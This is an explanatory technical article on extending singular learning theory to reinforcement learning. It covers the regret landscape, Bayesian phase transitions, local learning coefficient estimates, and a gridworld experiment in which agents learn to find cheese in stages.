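# Singular learning theory for reinforcement learning: stagewise development and the regret landscape

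## What are singular learning theory and the regret landscape?

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of mathematical statistics. It describes learning in models, such as neural networks, whose parameters are partly redundant, so that many different settings produce the same behaviour. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his students developed the theory over about two decades, mainly for models that learn from a fixed set of examples. In January 2026 five researchers extended it to reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives rewards and adjusts itself to earn more of them. Their extension centres on the regret landscape, a surface over all possible settings of a network's parameters. The height at each point is the gap between the performance those settings produce and the best achievable performance.

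In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) try to explain why an agent in training often behaves one way for a long time and then abruptly switches to another. Their theory predicts that these switches go from simple behaviour that scores badly to complex behaviour that scores well. They tested this in a gridworld, a small simulated grid in which an agent has to reach a goal. Chris Elliott, Einar Urdshals, David Quarel and Daniel Murfet work at Timaeus, a research organisation that applies SLT to AI safety, and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts is at Oxford. The November 2026 version corrects an assumption behind the main theorem, after Edmund Lau, an early contributor to the project, found an error in it.

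### Agents, policies and regret

In reinforcement learning, an agent picks an action at each step, and its environment moves from its current state to a new one and returns a reward, which may be zero. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, which gives a probability for each action in every state. Here a neural network computes those probabilities from its parameters, a long list of numbers written w. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run from start to finish.

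Researchers score a trajectory by adding up its rewards, usually after multiplying each one by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. This discounted total is called the discounted return. With γ = 0.98, a reward of 1 adds about 0.83 to the return on the tenth step and about 0.37 on the fiftieth, so an agent scores higher if it reaches its goal sooner.

The same policy can produce many trajectories, because the starting state varies and the policy itself picks actions at random. What matters is the average return over all of them, R(w). Regret is the shortfall:

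G(w) = R_max − R(w)

where R_max is the highest average return that any setting of the network achieves. Regret is zero for the best policies and positive for all others.

With only two parameters, one could draw regret as a relief map, with w as the position and G(w) as the altitude. Real networks have far too many parameters to draw, but the same geometry applies. The lowest points have zero regret. There may also be local minima higher up, where no small change to the parameters improves the policy, although a better policy exists elsewhere. Much of the theory concerns the competition between these minima.

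### Regular and singular models

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a theory of Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability distribution over parameters and updates it on data to get a posterior, which gives more weight to parameters that fit the data.

Classical statistics describes this process well for regular models, in which different parameters give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix is invertible. This matrix measures how fast the model's predictions change as the parameters move slightly in each direction. If it is invertible, moving in any direction changes the predictions to first order. Linear regression is normally regular. As data accumulate, the posterior of a regular model tends to a bell curve around one best parameter, with a width that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples.

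Neural networks fail both conditions. One common kind of unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights going into such a unit and halving the weights coming out doesn't change what the network computes. The best parameters therefore form a curve or a higher-dimensional set, and no single bell curve can describe the posterior around them.

In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Murfet explained that this redundancy is rather dull because it occurs throughout the parameter space. Redundancy is interesting when it differs between solutions. For example, a network that ignores part of its input can leave some weights free to take almost any value, while a network that uses that input needs precise values for them. Because of such differences, more data can make the posterior jump from one kind of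 solution to another, whereas in a regular model it would only narrow.

### Measuring complexity by volume

Comparing solutions requires a measure of how tightly each one constrains its parameters. The number of parameters is not enough, because some of them are free. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapts a global quantity of Watanabe's to a single low point of the landscape and defines it in terms of volume.

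Take a local minimum w* and a small tolerance ε. Collect all the nearby parameters whose regret exceeds that of w* by less than ε, and measure the volume V(ε) they fill. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and it does so according to the law

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant and m is a whole number, often 1, in which case the logarithm drops out. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. The higher λ is, the faster the set of nearly-as-good parameters shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter.

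For a regular model with d parameters, λ = d/2. The landscape near its minimum is a rounded bowl, so the parameters below height ε fill a d-dimensional ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √ε. Its volume is therefore proportional to (√ε)^d = ε^(d/2).

Free directions, along which the surface stays flat, lower λ. If a model has ten parameters but the surface rises along only eight of them, quadratically in each case, then λ is 4 instead of 5. A direction can also be partly free. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) point out in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that a direction along which the surface rises only as the fourth power contributes 1/4 instead of the usual 1/2. The contributions add up when the surface is a sum of separate terms, one for each direction, but not when it is a product of them. Lau and colleagues give the example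 w₁² · w₂⁴, which has two parameters but a λ of only 1/4.

λ is also roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters each time the tolerance halves. A solution with a high λ is more complex in this sense.

A minimal reinforcement learning problem shows how the coefficient works and a limitation of it. An agent chooses once between action A, which gives a reward of 1, and action B, which gives a reward of 0, so the best policy always picks A. The agent's policy has a single parameter w between −1 and 1.

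Suppose the agent picks B with probability w². The average return is 1 − w² and the regret is w². Regret stays below ε as long as w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. If the agent instead picks B with probability w⁴, the regret is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), and λ = 1/4. When ε = 0.0001, the interval covers 1% of the available range in the first case and 10% in the second.

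Both agents can pick B with any probability from 0 to 1, so they have the same possible policies, including the best policy and those close to it. They differ only in how the parameter w maps to a policy. At w = 0, the Fisher information is 4 for the first agent and 0 for the second, so the second is singular there in the strict sense.

So the LLC depends on how a network parametrizes a policy as well as on the policy's behaviour. Lau and colleagues proved that a smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse leaves the LLC unchanged. Their result doesn't cover squaring a parameter, because squaring has no smooth inverse at zero. In practice, LLCs are most informative for comparing different points in the training of the same network. In this literature, "a complex policy" means a policy that is complex as encoded by a particular network.

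Nobody can compute λ exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it. The method of Lau and colleagues starts from a trained network's parameters and takes many small, noisy steps, with a pull back towards the starting point. It averages how much the error rises over these steps and multiplies that average by a scaling factor, so the estimate is low if the error barely rises.

### What the coefficient had shown in supervised learning

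Before 2026, nearly all of this work concerned supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers. The surface in that setting is the loss, which measures prediction error. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent, which takes small steps downhill, each computed from a random batch of examples.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest early case. It studies a tiny network that compresses six features into two dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them. The network represents each feature as an arrow in a plane, and at certain solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The pentagon leaves one feature out and has a loss of 0.0687 and a λ of 7. The hexagon represents all six, with a loss of 0.0482 and a λ of 8.5. Its λ is 1.5 higher because it fixes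 three parameters that the pentagon leaves free, two for the sixth arrow and one for its offset, and each adds a half to λ.

During training, this network's loss fell in sudden steps while its estimated LLC rose in steps at the same moments. Chen and colleagues called this pattern "opposing staircases". They conjectured that a jump in the Bayesian posterior underlies each sudden change in gradient training. This remains a conjecture, but the toy model is a good place to test it because its coefficients can be worked out by hand.

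Transformers, the networks behind language models, are a harder case. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the LLC while training small transformers in two settings, and used its changes to divide training into stages. Most of the stages coincided with recognisable changes in the network's internal structure and behaviour. Discussing an earlier version on AXRP, Murfet said the language models had around three million parameters and went through four or five stages, mostly hard to see in the loss curve. Murfet also said it was unclear whether the same picture holds for very large models. Liam Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied transformers that see a few input-output pairs in their prompt and predict the next output. Elliott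 and colleagues cite this paper, too, as evidence of sudden transitions in which the LLC rises.

These studies belong to developmental interpretability, which studies how a network's structure forms during training, whereas most interpretability research examines the finished network. *Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, 2023) presented it as a research agenda for AI alignment, aimed at detecting, locating and preventing the sudden appearance of dangerous capabilities. One of its tools is an LLC restricted to a single component of a network. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) used this tool to follow attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, as they took on separate roles in a two-layer model.

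Researchers have since estimated the LLC in larger models, including language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model of 9 billion, but the evidence there is weaker. According to Ji and colleagues, the usual sampling settings at this scale move each weight by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions, so an estimate may describe a region far from the trained solution. They kept their samples close to the trained network and followed a one-billion-parameter model through 154 checkpoints as it learned to match brackets. Changes in a component's Fisher information, which supplies the quadratic part of its LLC estimate, correlated moderately with changes in how much the component mattered to the task. The median correlation was 0.51, and much of it reflected a trend shared by the whole model.

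### Two obstacles to the move from labels to rewards

Defining the LLC requires only a surface and a local minimum on it, and regret provides both. The definition doesn't depend on examples or answers. The theorem that connects λ to learning is harder to extend because of two features of reinforcement learning.

One difference from supervised learning is that rewards replace labels. In supervised learning, the model assigns a probability to each correct answer, and the standard loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. The model therefore provides the likelihood that Bayes' rule requires, which is the probability of the data under each parameter. A return of 0.83, by contrast, is a score rather than a probability, so there is no likelihood with which to update the prior. Elliott and colleagues instead use a generalized posterior, which weights parameters by their estimated regret.

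The other is that the data depend on the agent that gathers them. A classifier's predictions don't change the photographs it is trained on, and Watanabe's standard results assume independent examples from one fixed source. In reinforcement learning, the probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, each action under the policy, and each response from the environment. Every update to w changes the action probabilities, and therefore which trajectories are likely to come next. An agent that has learned to turn left at every junction, for example, collects almost no evidence about what lies to the right. To compare policies, the learner has to estimate the regret of one policy from trajectories that other policies produced.

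## Why can a simpler policy with higher regret be preferred?

Elliott and colleagues describe learning with a generalized posterior, a probability distribution over parameters that changes as trajectories accumulate. One region of parameter space is preferred to another when the posterior assigns it more probability. That probability depends partly on how well the region's best policy performs and partly on how many nearby parameters perform almost as well. With little data, a broad region of mediocre policies can hold more probability than a narrow region of excellent ones.

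### From rewards to a posterior

Elliott and colleagues convert returns into probabilities with a principle from control theory:

probability ∝ exp(−cost)

Each policy's prior is weighted by the exponential of its negative total estimated regret. If policy A's regret is 3 lower than policy B's, A gets e³, or about 20, times the weight of B, before any difference in the prior. This principle comes from work by Kalman and Todorov relating optimal control to optimal prediction, and is now usually called "control as inference". A consistency argument also supports the exponential. A learner should reach the same posterior whether it takes in two trajectories one after the other or both at once, and exponential weights ensure this because multiplying them adds the regrets.

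The data are trajectories, each stored with the parameters of the policy that produced it. The regret of a trajectory, g(τ), is the best achievable return minus its return. Averaging g over the data gives the average regret of the policies that produced them. But the learner needs the regret of a candidate policy w, which may never have been run.

Importance sampling closes this gap by multiplying each trajectory's regret by a weight, the trajectory's probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. In the earlier example, the agent chooses once between A (reward 1) and B (reward 0). Suppose a policy that picks each action half the time has produced 100 trajectories, and 50 of them chose B, with a regret of 1 each. For a candidate that picks B only 10% of the time, each of those 50 gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The candidate's estimated regret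 is 50 × 0.2/100 = 0.1, which equals its true regret.

The same method works for long trajectories, even if the learner knows nothing about how the environment behaves. The environment's contributions to a trajectory's probability are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio and leave only the action probabilities:

G_n(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Πₜ π_w(aₜ | oₜ₋₁) / π_wᵢ(aₜ | oₜ₋₁) ] · g(τᵢ)

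Here π_w(a | o) is the probability that the policy with parameters w picks action a after observation o, and wᵢ are the parameters that produced trajectory τᵢ. On average this estimate equals the true regret G(w), as long as the policies that gathered the data give some probability to every action the candidate might take. But the estimate can be very noisy. If the candidate is 1.1 times as likely as the original policy to pick each action of a 50-step trajectory, that trajectory gets a weight of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and a few like it can dominate the average.

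The generalized posterior combines this estimate with a prior φ(w):

p(w | D_n) ∝ exp(−nβG_n(w)) · φ(w)

D_n stands for the n trajectories and their policies. The constant β, called the inverse temperature, sets how strongly regret counts.

### The free energy of a region

A small neighbourhood U of a local minimum w₀ of the regret landscape has unnormalized weight Z_n(U), the integral of exp(−nβG_n(w))φ(w) over U. Its free energy is F_n(U) = −log Z_n(U), so a region with lower free energy has higher probability.

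With β = 1, a parameter whose regret exceeds that of w₀ by less than 1/n keeps at least e⁻¹, or 37%, of the weight that regret alone would give w₀. Parameters whose regret exceeds it by much more than 1/n keep almost none. The weight of the region is therefore roughly exp(−nG(w₀)) times the volume of parameters in it whose regret is within 1/n of the minimum. By the volume law behind the local learning coefficient (LLC), λ, that volume is proportional to n^(−λ), apart from a logarithmic factor. As n grows, the volume shrinks faster around a minimum with a higher λ, which counts against that minimum.

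The main theorem of Elliott and colleagues, Theorem 4.3, makes this precise for large n, with the noisy estimate G_n in place of the true regret:

Z_n(U) ≈ C · exp(−nβG_n(w₀)) · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1)

C does not depend on n, and m is the whole number from the volume law. In words, the weight of a region falls exponentially with the total estimated regret at its minimum, and also as a power of the amount of data, with λ as the exponent. Taking minus the logarithm, with β = 1, gives the free energy formula:

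F_n(U) = nG_n(w₀) + λ log n + lower-order terms

Watanabe's formula for supervised learning has the same form, with loss in place of regret. For suitable β, the average excess regret of parameters drawn from the posterior near w₀ is about λ/(nβ), so λ can be measured.

### When the preference switches

Compare a simple policy at minimum w₁ with a better but more complex one at w₂. Let δG be the extra regret of the simple policy, G(w₁) − G(w₂), and let δλ be the extra complexity of the better one, λ₂ − λ₁. Both are positive. Dropping the lower-order terms and the sampling noise,

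F_n(U₁) − F_n(U₂) ≈ n·δG − δλ·log n

The simple policy has the lower free energy as long as n·δG is smaller than δλ·log n. The two are equal at the critical data set size n*, which satisfies

n*/log n* = δλ/δG

Suppose δλ = 100 and δG = 0.1. The ratio is 1,000 and, with natural logarithms, n* is about 9,118.

| Trajectories (n) | Regret penalty on the simple policy (n·δG) | Complexity penalty on the better policy (δλ·log n) | Preferred |
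|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | 852 | simple |
| 9,118 | 912 | 912 | neither |
| 15,000 | 1,500 | 962 | better |

Probability depends exponentially on these differences, so the preferences are extreme. At 5,000 trajectories, the simple policy's region is more than 10¹⁵⁰ times as probable as the other. The switch is also abrupt, because near n* each trajectory changes the difference in free energy by about 0.09. The odds therefore go from 99 to 1 in favour of the simple policy to 99 to 1 against it within about 100 trajectories. Elliott and colleagues, following earlier work on supervised learning, call such a jump a Bayesian phase transition. Noise in G_n makes it come earlier or later on any particular data set, and a different prior can delay or remove it.

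A smaller gap in regret postpones the switch. Halving δG to 0.05 raises n* to about 19,800.

With more than two policies, the posterior may never favor some of them. Dividing the free energy by log n gives G·x + λ, where x = n/log n, so each policy is a straight line with its regret as the slope and its λ as the intercept. The posterior puts the most weight on the policy with the lowest line. For example, if a simple policy has a regret of 0.3 and a λ of 30, and an optimal one has a regret of 0 and a λ of 330, then a middle policy with a regret of 0.1 and a λ of 130 has the lowest line for x between 500 and 2,000. If the middle policy's λ is 280 instead, its line is never the lowest, and the posterior moves directly from the simple policy to the optimal one.

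The formula can't predict the training step at which the preference switches, because n* depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change which policies are good or the value of any λ, but it multiplies δG by 10. In the example, this lowers n* from 9,118 to about 647. Changing β has the same effect. Rewards have no natural scale, unlike the standard loss in supervised learning, which comes from a probability. The order in which the posterior prefers the policies stays the same when the units change.

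### What the theorem assumes

The January and February 2026 versions assumed that an optimal policy earns the best achievable return, R_max, on almost every trajectory. This assumption fails when some starting positions are better than others. Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, with a discount factor of 0.98, and starts either one step away or eleven steps away with equal probability. A perfect policy earns 1 from the near start and 0.82 from the far one. R_max is the average, 0.91, which the policy never earns on a single run. Measured against R_max, its trajectories have regrets of −0.09 and +0.09. These regrets average to zero, but the noise remains even when the policy is optimal, and the proof requires it to vanish there.

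The November version measures each trajectory against the best expected return from its own starting state, so both regrets in the example are zero. It still requires that no reachable trajectory earn more than this best return. Deterministic environments meet this condition, provided the model contains an optimal policy. In such an environment, the starting state and the actions determine the whole trajectory, so some policy produces any given trajectory with certainty, and its return can't exceed the best one. The condition can fail when outcomes depend on chance. If the best move in a game wins half the time, the best expected return is 0.5, but a win earns 1. Elliott and colleagues write that going much beyond the deterministic case will take new techniques.

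For minima that are not global, the paper adds a condition called relative finite variance. The condition compares what one trajectory contributes to the estimated regret of w and of w₀. The average squared difference between these contributions must be at most a constant times G(w) − G(w₀), so the noise has to fade as w approaches w₀. The paper proves this for optimal policies, given some bounds, and assumes it for the others. Every comparison with a simpler, higher-regret policy relies on the assumption, since that policy is at a minimum that is not global.

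Some of the requirements exclude common networks. The policy has to be a real analytic function of the parameters, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. The network in the gridworld experiment fails this requirement because it uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and have a kink at zero. It also ends in a softmax, which gives every action a positive probability, so it can approach a perfect gridworld policy but can't reach one.

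The proof also assumes that the data-gathering policies form a sequence that is fixed in advance and converges to a non-optimal policy, and that the trajectories are independent. So the theorem allows for data from many different policies, but it doesn't cover real training, in which each policy depends on earlier trajectories.

### Does gradient training follow the posterior?

The posterior weighs all parameters at once, whereas gradient training changes a single set of parameters in small steps. Both use the same objective, G_n, and Elliott and colleagues show that gradient descent on it amounts to a version of REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely when high returns follow them. But a shared objective does not guarantee that the posterior and gradient training develop in the same way, and they call the precise relationship between the two an open problem.

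The link from the Bayesian posterior to gradient training relies on the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Chen and colleagues conjecture that each sudden change in gradient training (a dynamical transition) has an underlying jump in the posterior between the same two regions of parameter space. The hypothesis doesn't include the converse, so the posterior may make jumps that training never makes. In their toy model, Chen and colleagues also sampled the posterior and confirmed the main transition that their formula predicted.

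For reinforcement learning, Elliott and colleagues count every trajectory used so far as data, so S training steps with B trajectories each give n = B·S. They predict that regret will stay level for long stretches and fall in sudden drops, and that the LLC will rise at each drop. Other researchers had already seen agents develop in stages, so the prediction about the LLC is more distinctive, and it is also easier to refute. If a new policy had both lower regret and a lower λ, it would have lower free energy, to leading order, at every n, and there would be no Bayesian transition to match the sudden change in training.

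A rise in the LLC at each drop wouldn't prove the hypothesis, however, because a rival explanation doesn't require a posterior. In deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units, gradient descent tends to move from one saddle point to the next. At a saddle point, the loss surface is level but still descends in some direction, so training slows down there and then speeds up. Each saddle has a lower loss than the last, and the solutions grow more complex along the way. Chen and colleagues discuss this work and suggest that singular learning theory (SLT) may supply the general principle behind it, but the two accounts could also differ.

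Several results connect gradient training to Bayesian posteriors in supervised learning. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which describes SLT as exact only for Bayesian learning, cites Khan and Rue, who derive stochastic gradient descent and many other optimizers as approximations to a single Bayesian rule. A more specific argument treats the randomness of small batches as thermal noise. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), this argument assumes small steps, small batches, and gradient noise that changes slowly across the landscape and is equally strong in every direction. Under these assumptions, training settles into a posterior whose temperature depends on the learning rate and the batch size. This result describes the end of a long run on a fixed data set, so it doesn't explain when stages occur during training. An older version of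 the argument is a worse fit for SLT because, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out, it requires bowl-shaped minima, which excludes the degenerate minima that the theory is about.

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, handles degenerate minima. Larsson studies a point moving downhill under constant random noise, in the limit where the downhill pull is so strong that a point starting at zero loss stays at zero loss. One example is the surface w₁²·w₂⁴, which is zero along two crossing lines. Away from the crossing, λ is 1/2 on the line w₁ = 0 and 1/4 on the line w₂ = 0. Larsson's calculation suggests that a point starting on the first line wanders until it hits the crossing, then stays on the second line. Noisy descent would thus drift towards solutions with a lower λ, as we would expect from the λ log n term. But Larsson derives only a candidate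 for the limiting motion and doesn't prove convergence to it. The result also assumes equal noise in all directions, and it covers movement between equally good solutions, whereas the stages in reinforcement learning trade simplicity for lower regret.

Critics of SLT disagree about how much the difference between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling matters. Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, sets it aside on the grounds that the two are quite similar in practice. A commenter on the post thought that people underrate the difference, and gave the example of networks that learn modular addition, which sometimes memorize the answers even though a general solution is available. Skalse's main complaint is that a low λ need not mean a simple function. The post describes a 15-parameter model of fourth-degree polynomials in which the intuitively more complex fit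 has the lower λ. Murfet replied that λ measures complexity relative to a particular model, and agreed that SLT doesn't yet explain why neural networks in particular generalize well. Murfet saw its value in explaining phase transitions, and Skalse agreed that it could help there, so this criticism does little to weaken a theory of stages. Murfet also listed questions SLT still had to settle, including how the posterior relates to gradient descent and whether relative finite variance holds in the cases of interest.

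A different objection applies even to a perfect Bayesian learner. Vaintrob's *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the free energy formula may need unrealistic amounts of data when a network has very many parameters, in the worst case exponentially many samples. The formula also depends on exact degeneracy, which a tiny imperfection destroys. For example, if the regret is w⁴, then λ = 1/4. Adding 0.000001·w² changes λ to 1/2, but the added term dominates only where the regret is below about 10⁻¹², so the posterior would need around a trillion trajectories to reflect the change. This seems to me the most serious objection to using n* as a quantitative prediction.

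The objection matters less for LLC estimates, because researchers compute them at a finite scale. With the equivalent of a thousand trajectories, an estimate for this example would still be near 1/4.

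## Do trained agents develop in the stages the theory predicts?

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated mouse that learns to find cheese. Its training went through clear stages, and on average the LLC estimate rose at each drop in regret. The order of the stages therefore fits the theory, but the timing doesn't, and the order has at least one other explanation.

### The mouse and the cheese

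The mouse moves on a walled 11 × 11 grid. The mouse and the cheese start in different cells, so there are 121 × 120 = 14,520 possible states. At each step the mouse goes up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it hits a wall. Reaching the cheese on step T ends the episode and earns a discounted return of γ^(T−1). A mouse that hasn't found the cheese after 64 steps earns nothing. With so few states, Elliott and colleagues could calculate the regret of any policy exactly.

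The cheese appears in a random cell in a fraction α of the episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. If α is 0, running to the corner is as good as running to the cheese, and the agent learns to run to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere, which is a case of goal misgeneralization. If α is 1, the corner has no special value. The main measurements use γ = 0.98 and α = 0.6, which puts the cheese in the corner in 40% of episodes. A caption in the paper gives this share as about a third, which is probably left over from the January version, where the example run used α = 0.68.

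The agent is a network with 15 convolutional layers, which scan the grid with small filters. Going by its layer sizes, it has about 200,000 parameters. It learns by REINFORCE with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. Each gradient step uses 9,600 parallel grids with 64 moves each. A full run takes 8,138 gradient steps, or about 5 billion moves, and roughly three hours on one graphics card.

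### The phases

Most runs at these settings pass through three phases:

| Phase | What the mouse does | Regret | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves up or left at random, with equal probability | 0.51 | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2b | takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese where possible | 0.37 | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | takes a shortest path to the cheese | 0 | 328.7 | 85.2 |

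The LLC figures are from Elliott and colleagues, who trained 25 agents from different random seeds. The regrets come from a separate calculation, not from the paper, and assume a mouse that follows each rule exactly. Phase 2b has a high regret because the mouse never reaches cheese below it or to its right, and 71% of random placements put the cheese there.

Even the highest LLC is far smaller than the 100,000 that a regular model with 200,000 parameters would have. As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication.

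Elliott and colleagues assign the phases automatically. A policy consists of four action probabilities for every state, so they measure the distance from the agent's probabilities to the nearest policy that follows a phase's rule exactly. They classify the agent as in that phase if the distance is less than 15% of the largest possible distance. When they vary this threshold between 8% and 16%, the number of checkpoints between phases 2b and 3 stays within 25% of its original value, but the number between phases 1 and 2b grows by up to 43% as the threshold shrinks. Above 16%, the method starts to misclassify phase 1 as phase 2b. Below 5%, it detects no phases at all, so the agents follow these rules only approximately.

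The settings change when the phases occur. The gradient step at which agents enter phase 2b closely follows a formula that Elliott and colleagues fitted to their runs, with an R² of 0.993:

step ≈ −180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1/(1−γ)

The quantity 1/(1−γ) is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter to the agent. It is 50 at γ = 0.98, and with α = 0.6 the formula gives about 990 gradient steps.

With some settings, not every agent goes through all the phases. In the January version's runs with α = 0.68 and γ = 0.99, agents sometimes went straight from phase 1 to phase 3. With α = 0.47 and the same γ, some hadn't reached phase 3 when training ended.

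### Is the LLC measuring something new?

The LLC estimate could merely be tracking something simpler, but it doesn't seem to track the size of the weights. Their overall norm rises steadily from about 70 to 77 during training, not in steps.

The LLC also does not change linearly with regret. If it did, it would rise by the same amount per unit of regret removed in both transitions. Elliott and colleagues compared these two ratios in the 23 runs that had all three phases, and a t-test rejected the hypothesis that they were equal (p = 9.9 × 10⁻⁵).

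The estimate also tends to fall late in phase 3, while the policy barely changes. In the January version, Elliott and colleagues attribute such declines to training finding simpler ways to encode the same policy. That would fit the theory, under which solutions with a lower λ are favoured when regret is equal. But the softmax at the end of the network could also explain the fall. As action probabilities approach 0 or 1, small changes to the parameters affect them less, so the estimate could fall without the network becoming any simpler.

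One measurement uses only episodes with the cheese in the corner. Phases 2b and 3 are both optimal in these episodes, with zero regret, but the LLC estimate often spikes or changes slope when the agent moves from one to the other. If this holds up, the LLC can be used to detect changes inside a network even when its performance stays the same.

The evidence is noisy, though. In the January version, the mean estimates on corner episodes were about 45, 103 and 246 for the three phases, with a standard deviation of 149 in the last phase. Elliott and colleagues put the finding in that version's abstract but later moved it to an appendix, which seems appropriate.

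### How reliable are the estimates?

Elliott and colleagues adapt the noisy sampling method of Lau and colleagues, so their estimate is nβ times the average rise in regret around a checkpoint. They run five chains of 6,000 steps each, which takes about five GPU-hours per checkpoint. Supervised learning takes much less compute. Carroll and colleagues, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), needed about one hour on a TPU for an entire training run.

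The sampling can go wrong in three ways. If the pull back to the checkpoint is weak and there is little noise, the sampler finds better policies than the checkpoint's, so it trains the agent instead of measuring it. If there is too much noise, the sampler drifts to policies no better than an arbitrary one. This is a particular problem in reinforcement learning because regret has a maximum, whereas the usual supervised loss can keep rising. If the pull is too strong, regret rises too little to distinguish from noise.

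Too much drift may well have affected the published numbers. In the January version, nβ was 1,000 and the mean estimate in phase 3 was about 560. Dividing the estimate by nβ gives an average rise in regret of 0.56, which is about the regret of an exact phase 1 policy at the settings used. The sampler therefore started from agents that could find the cheese and then sampled policies that mostly couldn't. If nβ was still 1,000 in the November version, the estimate of 328.7 means a rise of 0.33, nearly as much as the regret of phase 2b. The LLC is supposed to describe tolerances close to zero, but these estimates are more a measure of how easily a policy breaks under fairly large disturbances, which is a somewhat different kind of complexity from the one in the theorem.

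Nobody has proved that this sort of sampling converges for neural networks, even with good settings. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) points out that existing guarantees assume limits on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum. Even deep linear networks violate these assumptions.

But these networks are useful for testing samplers because researchers can calculate their LLCs exactly. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on them, in models of up to about 100 million parameters. Langevin sampling with RMSProp, which rescales each parameter's steps according to recent gradients, performed best. Elliott and colleagues use a sampler of this kind. The benchmark covers supervised regression, so it doesn't show that the sampler is equally accurate on a regret landscape.

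The estimates also depend on the sampler's settings. In an experiment in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, the LLC estimate for the same trained model varied log-linearly with the strength of the pull. Estimates are therefore safely comparable only if they were made with identical settings. Researchers mostly choose the settings by inspection. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes the usual warning signs, such as large spikes or independent chains that level off at different heights, and leaves the best way to tune the settings to future work.

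### Does the formula predict the timing?

The paper doesn't compare the timing of the phases with the free energy formula, but its numbers allow a rough comparison. An agent still in phase 2b at gradient step 2,000 has used at least 19 million trajectories. The difference in λ between phases 2b and 3 is about 200. With β = 1, the formula would still favour phase 2b at that point only if that phase's regret were below about 0.0002, but its regret is about 0.37. At that regret, the formula would start to favour phase 3 after about 4,600 trajectories, less than halfway through the first gradient step.

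This mismatch alone doesn't rule out the formula, because a much smaller β would move the switch to a later step. Predictions that don't depend on β are a fairer test, and the formula does poorly on those too.

According to the fitted formula, raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 at γ = 0.98 delays the first transition from about step 920 to about step 1,060, whereas the theory predicts an earlier transition. A higher α puts the cheese in a random cell more often, which gives phase 2b a larger advantage over phase 1. A phase 2b mouse hits any cheese above and to the left of it, while a phase 1 mouse usually misses it. The gap in regret therefore grows from about 0.13 to 0.15, which should reduce the critical data set size. One plausible reason for the delay, which the free energy formula has no term for, is that a phase 1 mouse finds randomly placed cheese in only one episode in twelve, so a higher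 α gives it fewer rewards to learn from.

The effect of γ at least has the predicted sign, but it is much larger than predicted. Raising γ from 0.97 to 0.99 at α = 0.6 narrows the gap by about 5%, which should delay the transition by slightly more than 5%. In the fitted formula, the transition moves from about step 740 to about step 1,740.

To leading order, the theory also predicts that agents should skip phase 2b, but 23 of the 25 went through it. As in the earlier example with three policies, the posterior favours the middle phase at some point only if the first transition adds less λ per unit of regret removed than the second. Here the first adds about 700 and the second about 540, so the posterior should jump directly from phase 1 to phase 3. If only phases 1 and 2b are compared, the posterior would switch to 2b at about 6,100 trajectories with β = 1, but by then it would already favour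 phase 3 over both.

The margin is small, since a mean LLC below 110 in phase 2b would reverse the result. But the t-test compares the same two ratios within each run, and its t value of 4.74 means the first ratio was higher on average.

All of this assumes that the agents follow the rules exactly, that the differences in λ don't change with α or γ, and that the LLC estimates are right relative to each other. The last assumption is the least certain. Still, on present evidence, the theory correctly predicts the order of the phases but not their timing.

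### Another explanation for the stages

This network doesn't meet all of the theorem's conditions. More importantly, the free energy formula requires the plateaus to be local minima, and they may not be.

Suppose a phase 2b mouse has the cheese one cell to its right. It never moves right, so it gets no reward. If it moved right 1% of the time in that state, its average reward there would be 0.01, and it would lose nothing elsewhere. So exact phase 2b isn't a local minimum for any network that can change its behavior in that state alone. Training could still stay there for a long time, because REINFORCE learns only from actions the agent tries, and by then the agent hardly ever moves right.

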